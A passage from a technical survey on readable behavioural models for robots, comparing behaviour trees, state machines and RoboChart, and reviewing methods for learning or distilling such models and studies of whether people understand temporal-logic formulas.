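The state machine for the delivery robot has 12 transitions, one from every state to every other. A flat state machine in which any of n behaviours may follow any other needs n(n − 1) transitions, which is 20 for five behaviours and 90 for ten. If the robot must also pull over during a fire alarm and then resume its work, the designer has to add eight transitions to the state machine. The same change to the behaviour tree takes one new branch with a selector, a condition and an action.

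A hierarchical state machine reduces the number of transitions by placing states inside other states. The designer can put collecting and delivering inside a state called job, and job and recharging inside a state called active. One transition from active to paused then covers all three behaviours, and one transition back returns the robot to whichever it left, if the notation can record which that was. The machine now needs six transitions instead of 12. If every new behaviour can interrupt all the existing ones in this way, each adds only two transitions, so ten behaviours need 18 instead of 90, but few robots fit this pattern. Iovino and colleagues point out that designers usually build these hierarchies by hand, and that machines that react to many events often end up fully connected anyway.

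Their 2024 experiment counted the edits needed to change the controller of a robot arm with a mobile base, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one node or link. They built each controller as a behaviour tree and as a state machine, using the same code for driving, grasping and placing. To avoid connecting every pair of states, they gave the state machine a central state that checks the situation after a failure and selects where to resume. They then added recharging to a small task, fetching one cube, and to a larger one, finding and fetching five.

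| | Behaviour tree | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| One cube: nodes and links | 27 | 24 |
| One cube: edits to add recharging | 8 | 8 |
| Five cubes: nodes and links | 153 | 114 |
| Five cubes: edits to add recharging | 6 | 26 |

In the larger state machine, nearly all the edits were transitions to and from the new state, because the robot may need to recharge at any point. The programmer also had to add a battery check to the code of the existing states. The larger tree needed only three new nodes and three links. The small tree needed four of each, because it also needed a sequence at its root to hold the new branch. The choice of notation made no significant difference to the robot's behaviour, either in simulation or in a version of the one-cube task on a real robot.

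After the change, the tree was still the larger diagram, with 159 elements to the state machine's 140. Iovino and colleagues estimate that a tree with M actions has about 7M − 1 elements, and that their kind of state machine has about 5M + 4, plus M − 1 for each behaviour that can interrupt all the others. With one such behaviour, the tree is larger for any task with more than four actions. With two, such as pausing and recharging, the state machine has about 7M + 2 elements and is always slightly larger than the tree. These counts are weak evidence of readability, because nobody was asked to read the diagrams.

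### What developers build in practice

Ghzouli and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for robot projects up to the end of 2021. They found 1,086 that used either of two state-machine libraries and 271 that used either of two behaviour-tree libraries. Use of the behaviour-tree libraries had grown almost tenfold since 2018, possibly because developers had adopted behaviour trees for the navigation software of ROS 2, the current version of the most widely used open-source robot framework.

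They then examined 75 state machines and 75 behaviour trees. The state machines had nine states on average and the trees had 26 nodes, but about a third of a tree's nodes only direct the ticks. Most of the models were simple. Sequences made up 56% of the control nodes, selectors 21%, decorators 16% and parallel nodes 7%. Only 14 of the state machines used hierarchy, the standard remedy for too many transitions, perhaps because machines with about nine states did not need it.

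The sample only partly supports the claim that trees are easier to reuse. Developers did reuse parts of trees, but when they needed a similar task again, they most often copied the existing branch and edited the copy. This happened in 48% of the tree models and 29% of the state machines. A fault corrected in one copy can therefore remain in another.

Ghzouli and colleagues also found many models hard to separate from the surrounding program. With PyTrees, even displaying the tree could require a working installation of the robot's software. This matters for verification because a model checker needs a model it can read without the rest of the program. These findings are five years old and cover only public projects, so they may not describe current commercial robots.

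### What both notations leave to code

Filippone and colleagues (2026) compared which parts of a mission each notation can express. Besides behaviour trees and state machines, they covered hierarchical task networks, in which a planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones, and BPMN, a standard for diagrams of business processes. They modelled 11 missions in each notation, including hospital deliveries, farming and warehouse work, and assessed how well each notation handled nine recurring needs. They then invited 83 experts to check the results, and 29 replied.

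Behaviour trees and state machines could cover all nine needs, and both were strong at reacting to events. But for timing, waiting, and communication with people, other robots or other systems, designers had to write code inside the actions or states. If the delivery robot should wait 20 seconds for a person to move and then ask them to step aside, the timer would typically be in the code for "stand still", and the diagram would be the same if the wait were 20 minutes. BPMN has symbols for timers and human tasks, but no built-in way to resume an interrupted mission. Task networks cannot express how a robot should react to events while it is running.

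Seven of the 29 experts disagreed with the assessment of timing, mostly because some libraries provide ready-made extensions. Their objection is reasonable for simple time limits, which Colledanchise and Ögren already list among the standard uses of decorators. Filippone and colleagues acknowledge that overall agreement may be too high. They recruited researchers whose work the comparison was based on, and respondents had to explain only neutral or negative answers.

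### RoboChart

RoboChart models include timing and communication. The notation is based on a small subset of the state-machine notation in UML, a standard language for software diagrams. A RoboChart model also lists what the robot's hardware provides, such as an "obstacle" event or a "move" operation. Its state machines belong to one or more controllers and can run in parallel.

Designers can use clocks, waiting times and deadlines. For the delivery robot, they could reset a clock when the robot enters the paused state and add a transition that applies after 20 seconds. Readers can then see the 20 seconds in the model, and verification tools can take it into account.

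RoboChart leaves out several features of ordinary state machines. For example, a transition cannot cross the boundary of a state that contains other states, and the conditions at a decision point must cover every case. These restrictions make it possible to work out the meaning of a whole model from the meanings of its parts. RoboTool does this automatically by translating the diagram into CSP (communicating sequential processes), a process algebra, or mathematical language for systems whose parts interact through shared events.

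A small example shows what this makes possible. Suppose the delivery robot has one state machine for driving and another for the lid of its parcel tray. The driving machine waits for the lid to lock before it moves, and reports when it has stopped. The lid machine waits for a report that the robot has stopped before it locks. In CSP, where an arrow means "and then":

DRIVE = locked → stopped → DRIVE

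LID = stopped → locked → LID

Each machine makes sense on its own, but when they run together, a shared event can happen only when both are ready for it. At the start, DRIVE is ready only for *locked* and LID only for *stopped*, so neither event can happen and the robot stays at the shelf forever. FDR, a model checker for CSP, can find this deadlock by exploring the combined states. One repair is to let the lid lock first whenever the robot starts from a standstill.

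FDR can check timing in a similar way, using a version of CSP in which a special event marks each unit of time. If the lid must lock within two units but takes three, the model reaches a point where time cannot advance without breaking the deadline. The locking time in the model must match the real lock's. FDR can also check refinement, which means that a simpler model, used as the specification, allows everything the first model can do.

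Writing a model precisely can reveal a fault in it. Researchers translated a published state machine for foraging robots into RoboChart. Each robot carries an object towards a nest, and if it has travelled beyond a set distance, it waits to pass the object to another robot. The analysis showed that a robot could store its object in the nest just after exceeding that distance. Two transitions then applied, and one sent the robot to wait to hand over an object it no longer had. The original diagram contained the same ambiguity, but it was hard to see.

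### How to choose

The number of possible interruptions is a good first criterion. If many events can interrupt the robot at any moment, and more are likely to be added, a behaviour tree will usually be easier to maintain. If the robot has a few modes that follow each other in a known order, a state machine is simpler. Iovino and colleagues, who generally favour trees, also expect state machines to be easier for short tasks in a controlled environment.

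RoboChart is the better choice when a robot acts in parallel or has strict timing requirements. Neither of the main behaviour tree libraries defines how simultaneous actions interact, so a tree alone is not enough to show that a lid and a set of wheels will never wait for each other. It is also not enough to show that the robot meets a requirement such as "stop within half a second" when the timer is inside an action's code. A team that only needs an action to give up after a minute can use a decorator in a behaviour tree.

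Behaviour trees currently have the best support for software that will run directly on a robot. The experts in Filippone and colleagues' survey were generally positive about PyTrees and BehaviorTree.CPP, which has a graphical editor called Groot. Their opinions of state-machine tools were more mixed. SMACH appears to be nearing end of life, although newer libraries such as YASMIN and SMACC2 support ROS 2. RoboChart's main strength is analysis, and generating code from its models raises the question of whether the code matches the model. A team that plans to verify a tree should find out how large a tree its checker can handle.

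The choice also depends on who must read the model. An operator who wants to know what the robot may do next can follow the arrows of a small state machine, but with a behaviour tree they must work through the ticks in their head. An engineer adding a behaviour may prefer the tree, because they can change one branch without studying the rest. For readers who need to see the goals behind a decision, a belief-based agent may be more suitable than any of these notations, because it stores its beliefs and goals explicitly.

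A team can also combine notations. Iovino and colleagues describe a design in which people switch between modes in a state machine, and each mode contains a behaviour tree. Filippone and colleagues recommend such combinations, but warn that the models need explicit connections, which can move complexity from the diagrams into the software that joins them. For the delivery robot, a tree could handle everyday decisions while a small RoboChart model covers the lid and the wheels. The team would then have to ensure that "deliver parcel" in the tree never starts the wheels without going through the part checked in RoboChart.

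## Learning a readable model from demonstrations or a trained policy

A program can learn a behavioural model from human demonstrations of a task, extract one from a neural network that already performs the task, or reconstruct one from a robot's operating logs. This saves engineers the work of writing the model by hand, but the resulting model may not match the behaviour it came from.

How much a mismatch matters depends on whether the learned model controls the robot. A behaviour tree learned from demonstrations normally runs on the robot, so a proof about the tree covers the robot's decisions. A tree that imitates a neural network that stays in control is only a surrogate model, and a proof about it may not hold for the network.

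### From recorded actions to a behaviour tree

Suppose someone drives the delivery robot by remote control for an afternoon. Several times a second, the software records the battery level, the distance to the nearest person, whether there is a parcel on board, and the action the operator has chosen. *Learning Behavior Trees from Demonstration* (French, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presented BT-Espresso, an algorithm that turns a table of such records into a behaviour tree.

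It starts by fitting a decision tree, which asks one question at a time about the current state and ends at a leaf that names an action. The learning program picks the questions that best separate the recorded actions. For the delivery robot, the result might be:

```
battery below 20%?
  yes:  person within 1.5 m?   yes: stand still    no: recharge
  no:   person within 1.5 m?   yes: stand still
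                               no:  parcel on board?   yes: deliver

no:  collect
```

Next, the algorithm turns each path from the top to a leaf into a rule. "Stand still" has two leaves, so its rule is "(battery low and person near) or (battery not low and person near)". Espresso, a logic minimiser first used in chip design, shortens this to "person near".

Finally, the algorithm builds a behaviour tree with one sequence for each action, placing the conditions before the action. If a rule has alternatives, a selector holds them. A parallel node at the root ticks all the sequences, but only one action runs at a time because the rules exclude one another. In a hand-written tree, the order of the branches can give people priority over recharging, whereas the learned tree includes "no person near" among the conditions for recharging. An engineer who wants to add a fire-alarm behaviour should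 put it in a selector above the learned tree, because under the parallel node it would run alongside whichever learned action was active.

*RE:BT-Espresso* (Wathieu, Groechel and colleagues, 2022) improved the conversion. Espresso treats "distance below 1.5 m" and "distance below 0.8 m" as unrelated conditions, so the original algorithm could put both in one rule. The new version removes the redundant one and checks a condition only once if all the alternatives in a rule share it. These changes shortened 1,649 of 2,250 generated trees, by a median of 7.8%.

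The new algorithm also gives users more to edit. If the operator sometimes recharged and sometimes collected a parcel in what looks like the same state, BT-Espresso keeps only the more frequent action, while the new algorithm can offer both when they are almost equally common. It also records the previous action, so it can find sequences such as turn, drive, turn. It presents these findings as suggested subtrees because attaching them automatically would cause conflicts with the rest of the tree. The user decides which to add and can choose among versions of the whole tree with different amounts of detail.

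Wathieu and colleagues tested whether the algorithm could recover randomly generated behaviour trees from data those trees produced. It came closer to the original than BT-Espresso on 54 of 234 subtrees, did equally well on 178 and did worse on two. No human gave demonstrations or edited a tree in this test, so it shows that the conversion works but not that non-programmers can use the result.

### What the demonstrator never showed

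If an operator recharges the robot every lunchtime, when the battery is still at 60%, the demonstrations don't show what to do at 10%. The learned tree will still choose some action at 10%, and the diagram doesn't mark this choice as a guess. In *Combining Context Awareness and Planning to Learn Behavior Trees from Demonstration*, Gustavsson, Iovino and colleagues (2021) criticise the decision-tree approach because the robot can only do what someone has demonstrated and the finished tree contains conditions irrelevant to the task.

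A planner can build a behaviour tree from a demonstration. A worker drags the robot's arm to each position and selects "pick", "place" or "drop" on a screen. An engineer has already listed what each action requires and what it achieves. The planner takes the situation at the end of the demonstration as the goal and works backwards. To place an object, the robot must be holding it, so the planner adds a branch that picks it up. Picking it up requires an open gripper, so the planner also adds a branch that opens the gripper. The robot can then recover from a closed gripper even if the worker never demonstrated how.

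This method relies on the engineer's list. If a cup must also be upright to be picked up and the list omits this, the tree will omit it too. The list also contains numbers that someone may want to change. For example, "place" counts as successful if the object ends up within 5 cm of its target.

Users can also revise a tree without editing its nodes. Iovino, Styrud and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Learning Behavior Trees in Collaborative Robotic Applications*, combine demonstrations with genetic programming, which makes random changes to a population of trees and keeps those that perform best in simulation. A user who dislikes the result can stop the search and restart it with another demonstration. The score deducts one point for each millimetre by which an object misses its target and, to keep trees short, ten points for each node. An extra node therefore raises the score only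 if it improves accuracy by more than a centimetre or prevents a failure or timeout.

Both planner-based systems start from ready-made actions. *Beyond Predefined Actions* (Cáceres Domínguez, Schaffernicht and Stoyanov, 2025) presents a method that learns the movements together with the tree's structure from single demonstrations.

### Inferring a program from a motion trace

For a task that repeats, such as an inspection round, a short program with loops can be easier to read than a tree. Program induction infers such a program from a recording. *From explanation to synthesis* (Burke, Penkov and Ramamoorthy, 2019) did this with one demonstration by a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The robot pointed its arm at four coloured blocks in turn and then at a toy duck, where it reversed direction.

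They assumed that any such movement is a chain of simple controllers, each of which drives the joints towards one goal position at a speed that depends on the remaining distance. A statistical search found the goals and the moments at which the robot switched between them. To narrow the search, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the robot's movements from camera images and looked for goals in the parts of the image that most affected its predictions. Similar goals then received the same number, which turned the recording into a string of symbols. Finally, a program searched the string for repeated passages and for passages that run forwards and then backwards. In simplified form, the result was:

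```
repeat 6 times:
    visit blocks 2, 1, 4, 0, then the duck
    visit blocks 0, 4, 1, 2, then the duck
visit blocks 2, 1, 4, 0, then the duck
```

An operator can read the program and change the number of rounds, the order of the blocks or the list of goals. But the robot still depends on further neural networks to locate each goal in the camera image. These networks allowed it to visit the blocks in the right order even after Burke and colleagues rearranged them.

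The program that produced the demonstration looped forever, but the inferred program stops after six and a half rounds because the recording ended there. A finite recording cannot show which was intended, so an operator has to check every loop count. The method also misses similarities that are obvious to people. In a second task, the robot took apart a tower of blocks and rebuilt it, and the method found a plain sequence of 15 different controllers. It treated placing a block at each height as a separate action, so the program has no general action for stacking.

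The original method also assumed that a robot moves towards the objects that matter, which fails when some of them are obstacles. *Semi-supervised Learning From Demonstration Through Program Synthesis* (Smith and Ramamoorthy, 2020) corrected this for a wheeled inspection robot on a simulated oil rig by favouring goals close to the path the robot took. The corrected method recovered the same order of visits with and without obstacles. Smith and Ramamoorthy note that reading the resulting program requires some programming skill.

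### Extracting a tree from a neural policy

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Many robots now learn their policies through reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Nobody can read the resulting behaviour from the network's weights, but in policy distillation, a program records the actions the network outputs in different states and fits a decision tree to them.

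A recording of the network at work is not enough. It contains only the states the network reaches, and after one mistake the tree may put the robot in a state the recording does not cover. An older algorithm, DAgger, addresses this by running the imitator and labelling the states it visits with the network's choices. VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, also takes into account how much is at stake in each state:

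1. **Run.** Run the current policy for several episodes and record the states it visits. In the first round this policy is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. **Label.** Give each state to the network, store the action it chooses, and add these pairs to those from earlier rounds.
3. **Weight.** Calculate how costly a wrong action could be in each state.
4. **Refit.** Draw a new training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and fit a new decision tree to it.
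5. **Repeat.** After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

The weight of a state s is

ℓ(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total future reward if the network acts from s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total if the robot first takes action a and the network acts from then on. Suppose the network would earn 10 points in an empty corridor, or 9 after the worst possible first action. The weight is 10 − 9 = 1. At the top of a staircase the network would also earn 10, but the worst first action leads to −90, so the weight is 10 − (−90) = 100. The staircase counts a hundred times as much as the corridor when the program decides which questions to put in the tree.

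Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on simple games and simulations. For the Atari game Pong, it produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score. DAgger's tree needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Both trees used the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, not the raw image.

In a smaller version of Pong, perfect play in trials did not guarantee that a controller would never lose. The network and a tree with 31 nodes both played perfectly, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The network did not make this mistake. Adding one question at the top of the tree fixed the fault, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The proof does not apply to the network, which might have other faults.

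### Later work on distilled trees

Bastani and colleagues also proved that a tree could keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, but only for ten time steps and with simplified physics. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) checked a version of this task for 200 steps. They selected six tree-based policies with almost perfect scores, three of them made with VIPER. The verifier proved all six safe for ten steps but none for all 200, and it could prove one safe for only 27. Some of these results may be too cautious, because the method overestimates which states are reachable. But one of the VIPER trees did fail from 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions, a rate so low that a thousand test runs would almost certainly have missed the problem.

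König and colleagues then used the verifier's counterexamples for training. They traced each failure back to an earlier state and started half of the new training episodes from such states. In a task where a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, this training produced a tree with a complete 200-step proof in 53 of 60 attempts, compared with 46 when the extra training used ordinary starting positions. On the pole task, the average number of proven steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. The tree itself is the controller here, so the proofs cover the policy that runs, as long as the equations describe the real cart and car.

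Work closer to robotics has used distillation for narrower purposes. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) used a language model to supervise a robot's motion controller and step in when it got into trouble, and distilled the model's decisions into a tree during operation. Without the language model, the final tree made the right decision in 18 or 19 of 20 new layouts. Hand-written rules did equally well, though the robot reached its goal about a tenth sooner with the tree. The method also checks afterwards whether each decision had the expected effect and corrects the tree if it did not, since the language model can also be wrong.

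In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled neural policies for teams of simulated drones into decision trees. The drones move on a 20 by 20 grid, exchange messages and try to reach three targets without colliding. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of test states. For a team of five drones that follow the trees, a model checker calculated a collision probability of 0.3% per episode, below the limit of 1%. Here, though, the purpose of the trees was to learn about the networks.

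### Why 98% agreement is not enough

Fidelity is the share of decisions on which the surrogate and the original policy agree. Even when fidelity is high, the two can be likely to disagree at some point in a run, because a robot makes many decisions in a row. If disagreements are independent, the chance of none in n steps is the fidelity raised to the power n. At 98% fidelity, the policies would disagree at least once in about 64% of 50-step runs (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64).

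| Fidelity per step | No disagreement in 50 steps | No disagreement in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 98% |

Real disagreements are not independent. In Farooq and Iqbal's study, 68% of them occurred in crowded areas, where a drone had at least three neighbours in range. This clustering can leave more runs without any disagreement than the table suggests, but it also means that disagreements occur more often in difficult situations. Only 7% occurred when another drone was very close, which helps to explain why the trees and networks had similar collision rates.

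Farooq and Iqbal also give a worst-case bound that does not require independence. While the two policies choose the same actions from the same starting state, they produce the same run. The network can therefore cause a collision that the tree would have avoided only if they disagree at some point. With a disagreement rate of ε per step, the probability of that within H steps is at most H × ε. If p̂ is the tree's collision probability, the network's is at most

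p̂ + H × ε

With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, this gives a bound of 0.003 + 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. To guarantee that the networks stay below the 1% limit, the disagreement rate would have to be at most 0.0035%, or about one decision in 28,600. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 86,000 independent test decisions without a single disagreement.

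Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the bound is useless at these values. They therefore simulated 10,000 episodes with the original networks and measured a collision rate of 0.2%. This is good evidence about the networks in that simulation, but it comes from testing and would be just as strong without the trees. The trees and networks agreed less closely on other properties. The share of episodes in which the drones reached all three targets was 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks.

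A proof about a surrogate therefore applies to the robot only if the surrogate itself controls the robot, or if someone has shown that its disagreement with the original policy is too small or too harmless to affect the property. The latter is hard to show by sampling. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a stricter standard: both models must give the same answer for every input in a chosen range. If the original policy is a collection of decision trees, a single equivalent tree always exists, although checking that two such models are equivalent can take an impractical amount of computation. That existence result does not cover neural networks.

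Running the tree is usually simpler, and the team then has to accept whatever performance it loses.

### Size, readability and performance

How much performance a tree loses depends partly on how large it may grow.

| Task | Size of the tree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 31 nodes | Score of 0, on a scale from −21 to 21 |
| Atari Pong | 127 nodes | Score of 20 |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | Score of 21 |
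| Simulated running robot | 9,757 nodes | Reward of 4,014, against 4,189 for the network |
| Five drones | About 1,800 questions per drone | 97.9% fidelity |
| Five drones | About 4,200 questions per drone | 98.3% fidelity |
| Power grid | 199 nodes | 78.3% fidelity |

The last row comes from *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026). The low fidelity overstates the disagreement, because the tree's choice was among the network's top three actions in 99.9% of states. Larger models are not always more faithful. A random forest of 100 trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, agreed with the network in only 63.3% of states.

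In Pong, gaining the last point on the scale takes more than 600 extra nodes. The drone trees more than double in size to gain another 0.4 percentage points. An engineer can still explain a single decision of a tree with 1,800 questions by following its path, which has at most 15 questions. But nobody can read all 1,801 leaves and then predict what the drone will do. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this criticism of large VIPER trees. Farooq and Iqbal accordingly leave the full tree to the model checker and suggest that people inspect extracts of eight to 15 nodes that lead to possible collisions.

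Better inputs can improve a tree more than extra size. Trees that used the drones' 14 raw measurements reached a fidelity of 78.2%. Supplying calculated quantities, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised fidelity to 97.9% at the same depth. One reason, given in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), is that a standard decision tree compares one quantity at a time with a threshold, so it needs many comparisons to express a rule that depends on position and momentum together. With a single input that combined the two, a tree of depth seven was enough for good control. The person reading the tree must then understand the combined quantity, and the software that calculates it also needs checking.

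Imitation may be the wrong method if the model has to be very small. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) points out that imitating a complicated policy can waste a small tree's few tests on the policy's details. Searching directly for the small tree that performs the task best can give much better results.

### Drawing a graph from a deployed robot's logs

Decision trees need named inputs, such as distance or battery level. Many newer robot arms use policies that act directly on camera images, and their logs are mostly video. *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) summarises such logs as a diagram of what the robot did and how it turned out.

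The program takes a set of recorded runs, each marked as a success or a failure. At each time step, the part of the policy that processes the camera images produces a long list of numbers. The program averages these lists over short windows of time and groups similar windows into a chosen number of behaviours, so that each run becomes a sequence of behaviours. It then merges the sequences into one graph. The number on each arrow is the fraction of departures from the first behaviour that led to the second. If the robot left "grasp bowl" 50 times and moved to "lift bowl" 40 of those times, that arrow gets 0.8. A vision-language model writes a caption for each behaviour, and users can click on a behaviour to watch the recordings it came from.

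Bauer and colleagues tested the graphs with 18 people and three tasks on a real robot arm: setting a table, preparing a tray and cooking. Participants studied 60 runs of each task and chose which new demonstrations would improve the policy most. They used a graph for one task, videos for another and their choice of the two for the third, where 16 of the 18 chose the graph. Participants rated time pressure about 40% lower and effort about 38% lower with the graph than with videos.

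However, the quality of their decisions did not reliably differ between graphs and videos. The researchers could compare each choice with the best one available because they had already retrained the policy on every possible set of new demonstrations. The graph saved effort without an obvious loss of information, at least with 60 runs per task, which is few enough for people to watch.

The graphs also helped estimate how far a robot had got with its task. Across 43 sets of recordings, these estimates had less than half the average error of the best alternative. The graphs were slightly worse than a specialised model at predicting whether a run would succeed. The grouping of behaviours is less certain. On the three real tasks, the boundaries between behaviours often didn't match the moments when the gripper opened or closed, which the researchers used as a rough guide to the boundaries between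 steps. The researchers also chose some settings because the resulting graphs looked clearer.

A behaviour graph looks like a state machine, but it describes past runs and does not control anything. This limits what a reader can conclude from it in several ways:

- **Missing arrows.** If no run out of 60 went from "carry pan" to "drop pan", the robot may still do so in up to 4.9% of runs, by the same 95% calculation as for failure-free tests.
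- **Hidden branches.** To keep diagrams simple, the software by default hides branches that fewer than 2% of runs followed. With 60 runs, this removes anything that happened only once, which could be the most dangerous event in the log.
- **Paths that never occurred.** Suppose half the runs grasp a cup by the handle, lift it and succeed, while the other half grasp it by the rim, lift it and fail. Both pass through "lift", so the graph also contains a path from the handle to failure, with a probability of 25%. Bauer and colleagues offer an alternative diagram that keeps different histories apart, but it grows with the number of different orders in which the robot does things.

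The graph is therefore better suited to finding hazards and requirements that the designers missed than to proving anything about the robot.

Other researchers look for readable features inside vision-language-action models, the large networks that turn images and an instruction directly into movements. Bauer and colleagues cite work which found that activity patterns inside these networks correspond to the robot's current behaviour, and that changing the patterns can steer that behaviour. Such features are closer to the cause of an action than a summary of logs is. But a list of features does not specify what the robot will do in each situation, so it is not yet a behavioural model that can be checked against a requirement.

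## Testing whether people understand the model

A tester can check whether a behavioural model is intelligible by showing it to readers, describing a situation and asking what the robot will do next. The tester can also plant a fault in the model and ask readers whether they would approve it. For both methods, the tester must know the right answer beforehand.

Tests need to score accuracy, confidence and preference separately because they can diverge. For example, the behaviour graphs in the previous section saved effort without reliably improving decisions. Confidence matters because a reader who is wrong but certain will approve the model without the checks an unsure reader could make, such as running a simulation or asking a colleague.

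### Signal temporal logic

Two of the most direct tests used formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), the relative of LTL for measured quantities and time intervals. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a number, and its operators carry an interval. G[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every moment from a to b time units from now, and F[a,b] φ means that it holds at one or more of those moments. A formula for the delivery robot could be:

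G[0,60](distance to nearest person > 0.5) ∧ F[0,60](distance to office < 1)

This means that the robot stays more than half a metre from everyone for the next minute, and comes within a metre of the office at some point during that minute.

When one operator is inside another, the inner interval is counted from a time in the outer interval. For example, F[0,30] G[0,10](speed < 0.01) means that the robot stays practically still for ten seconds, starting at some point in the next 30 seconds, so the stop may last until second 40.

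The first formula does not guarantee that the robot reaches the office and waits there, because a robot that drives past the door without slowing down also satisfies it. A reader who pictures the robot stopping at the door has found one run that satisfies the formula and serves its purpose, but has not ruled out runs that satisfy the formula without serving that purpose.

### Judging plans for capture the flag

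In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge plans for a game played on a grid. A blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red opponents. Participants saw a starting position and a formula that constrained the blue team's plans, then decided whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Each person made 30 judgements and earned extra money for correct ones.

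Mean accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the formulas were valid (they guaranteed a win), so someone who answered "valid" every time could expect to score 50%.

Participants tended to judge formulas valid. Most of their answers were right for valid formulas but wrong for formulas that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a safety review this is the worse error, because the reviewer approves a model that permits an accident.

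The researchers presented the constraints as raw formulas, as indented English with one condition per line, and as decision trees. They detected no difference in accuracy between the three formats, although participants tended to prefer the English. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot be the only source of difficulty. Formula length had no detectable effect either, but all the formulas were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

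People who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (rank correlation 0.28). However, the 13 who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly less confident when wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful.

Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic makes systems interpretable to people. Three cited social-science research to support their method. None tested whether anyone other than the authors could interpret the results.

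### Making readers work through examples

A natural remedy is to make people try out plans before they answer. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL* with a similar game, in which one blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps while keeping away from stationary opponents. Each participant judged ten formulas as valid or invalid. One group just answered. The other two used active learning, which required them to draw three winning plans that satisfied the formula before answering "valid", or one losing plan before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any plan that violated the formula.

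| Group | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| No active learning | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Active learning | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Active learning with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Mean accuracy was 65% overall, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. Drawing plans roughly doubled the time people spent without clearly improving their answers. When they received no feedback, 34% of the plans they drew did not satisfy the formula.

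Drawing correct plans was not enough either. When a formula was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn plans that satisfied it. Three winning plans don't prove that a formula is valid, because a single losing plan would make it invalid. A participant who understood this described a better approach: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged."

The bias towards "valid" did not reappear in this experiment, possibly because answering "valid" took more work than answering "invalid" in two of the groups.

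The accuracies in the two studies, 45% and 65%, can't be compared directly because the later study offered two answers instead of three, so guessing alone would give 50%. If people either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew about 17% of the answers in the first study and 30% in the second. That gap is smaller, but the studies also differed in ways that are hard to correct for. Hurley and colleagues used longer formulas, with 43 to 97 symbols, which should make the task harder. They also excluded eight of their 51 participants for giving up, which probably raised the average. The effect of active learning can be judged only from their own experiment, where it was at most small.

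### What people misread in LTL

A wrong answer is more useful if it reveals what the reader misunderstood. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) classified the errors that students and researchers made with short LTL formulas. In one round, 57 students on a logic course got 23% of their translations from LTL into English wrong, and 47% of those from English into LTL. Among 29 researchers who already knew LTL, the figures were 15% and 28%, so both groups made fewer errors reading formulas than writing them.

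The most common mistake is to think that "until" does not require its second part to happen. About half of the students made it in at least one formula. They would wrongly conclude that a robot that stays stopped forever and never waits satisfies ¬moving U waiting. A rarer mistake is to think that the robot must start moving as soon as the wait begins, although the formula does not constrain what happens from then on.

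When people write formulas, they most often leave out G. Without it, stopped → X ¬moving constrains only the first step of the run. A robot that starts in the waiting state satisfies this formula whatever it does after a later emergency stop.

Some misreadings come from the notation. Students misunderstood the keyword "after", which meant "in the next state" in their software. Greenman and colleagues renamed it "next_state" for a later round, and their data suggest this helped.

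### Evidence that people can use readable models

People do better when the question is narrower. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built a tool for exploring how a trained neural policy drives a simulated car on a motorway. Users choose from menus how a video clip should start and end and what should happen in between. For example, they can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, finishes in lane 4 and at some point is no longer behind a car. The software turns these choices into a version of LTL for finite runs and finds matching clips in a library of recordings.

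Forty people recruited online matched such queries with clips and with descriptions in English, and they needed no training in logic to do so. Each question had four possible answers. On four of the six questions, about 90% of participants were right. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring what had to happen in the middle of the clip.

This result is compatible with the low scores in capture the flag. Participants in the motorway study had to recognise what a query describes, whereas the capture-the-flag players had to work out everything a formula allows. An engineer who approves a robot has to do the second task.

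Amitai and colleagues also tested whether 13 graduate students could find a fault in a car's behaviour. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then it tried to crash. Four of the eight students who could ask for clips identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched an automatically chosen selection. The groups were too small to establish that the tool caused the difference. The tool can also show only behaviour in its library, so a search that returns no clips does not prove that the car never behaves that way.

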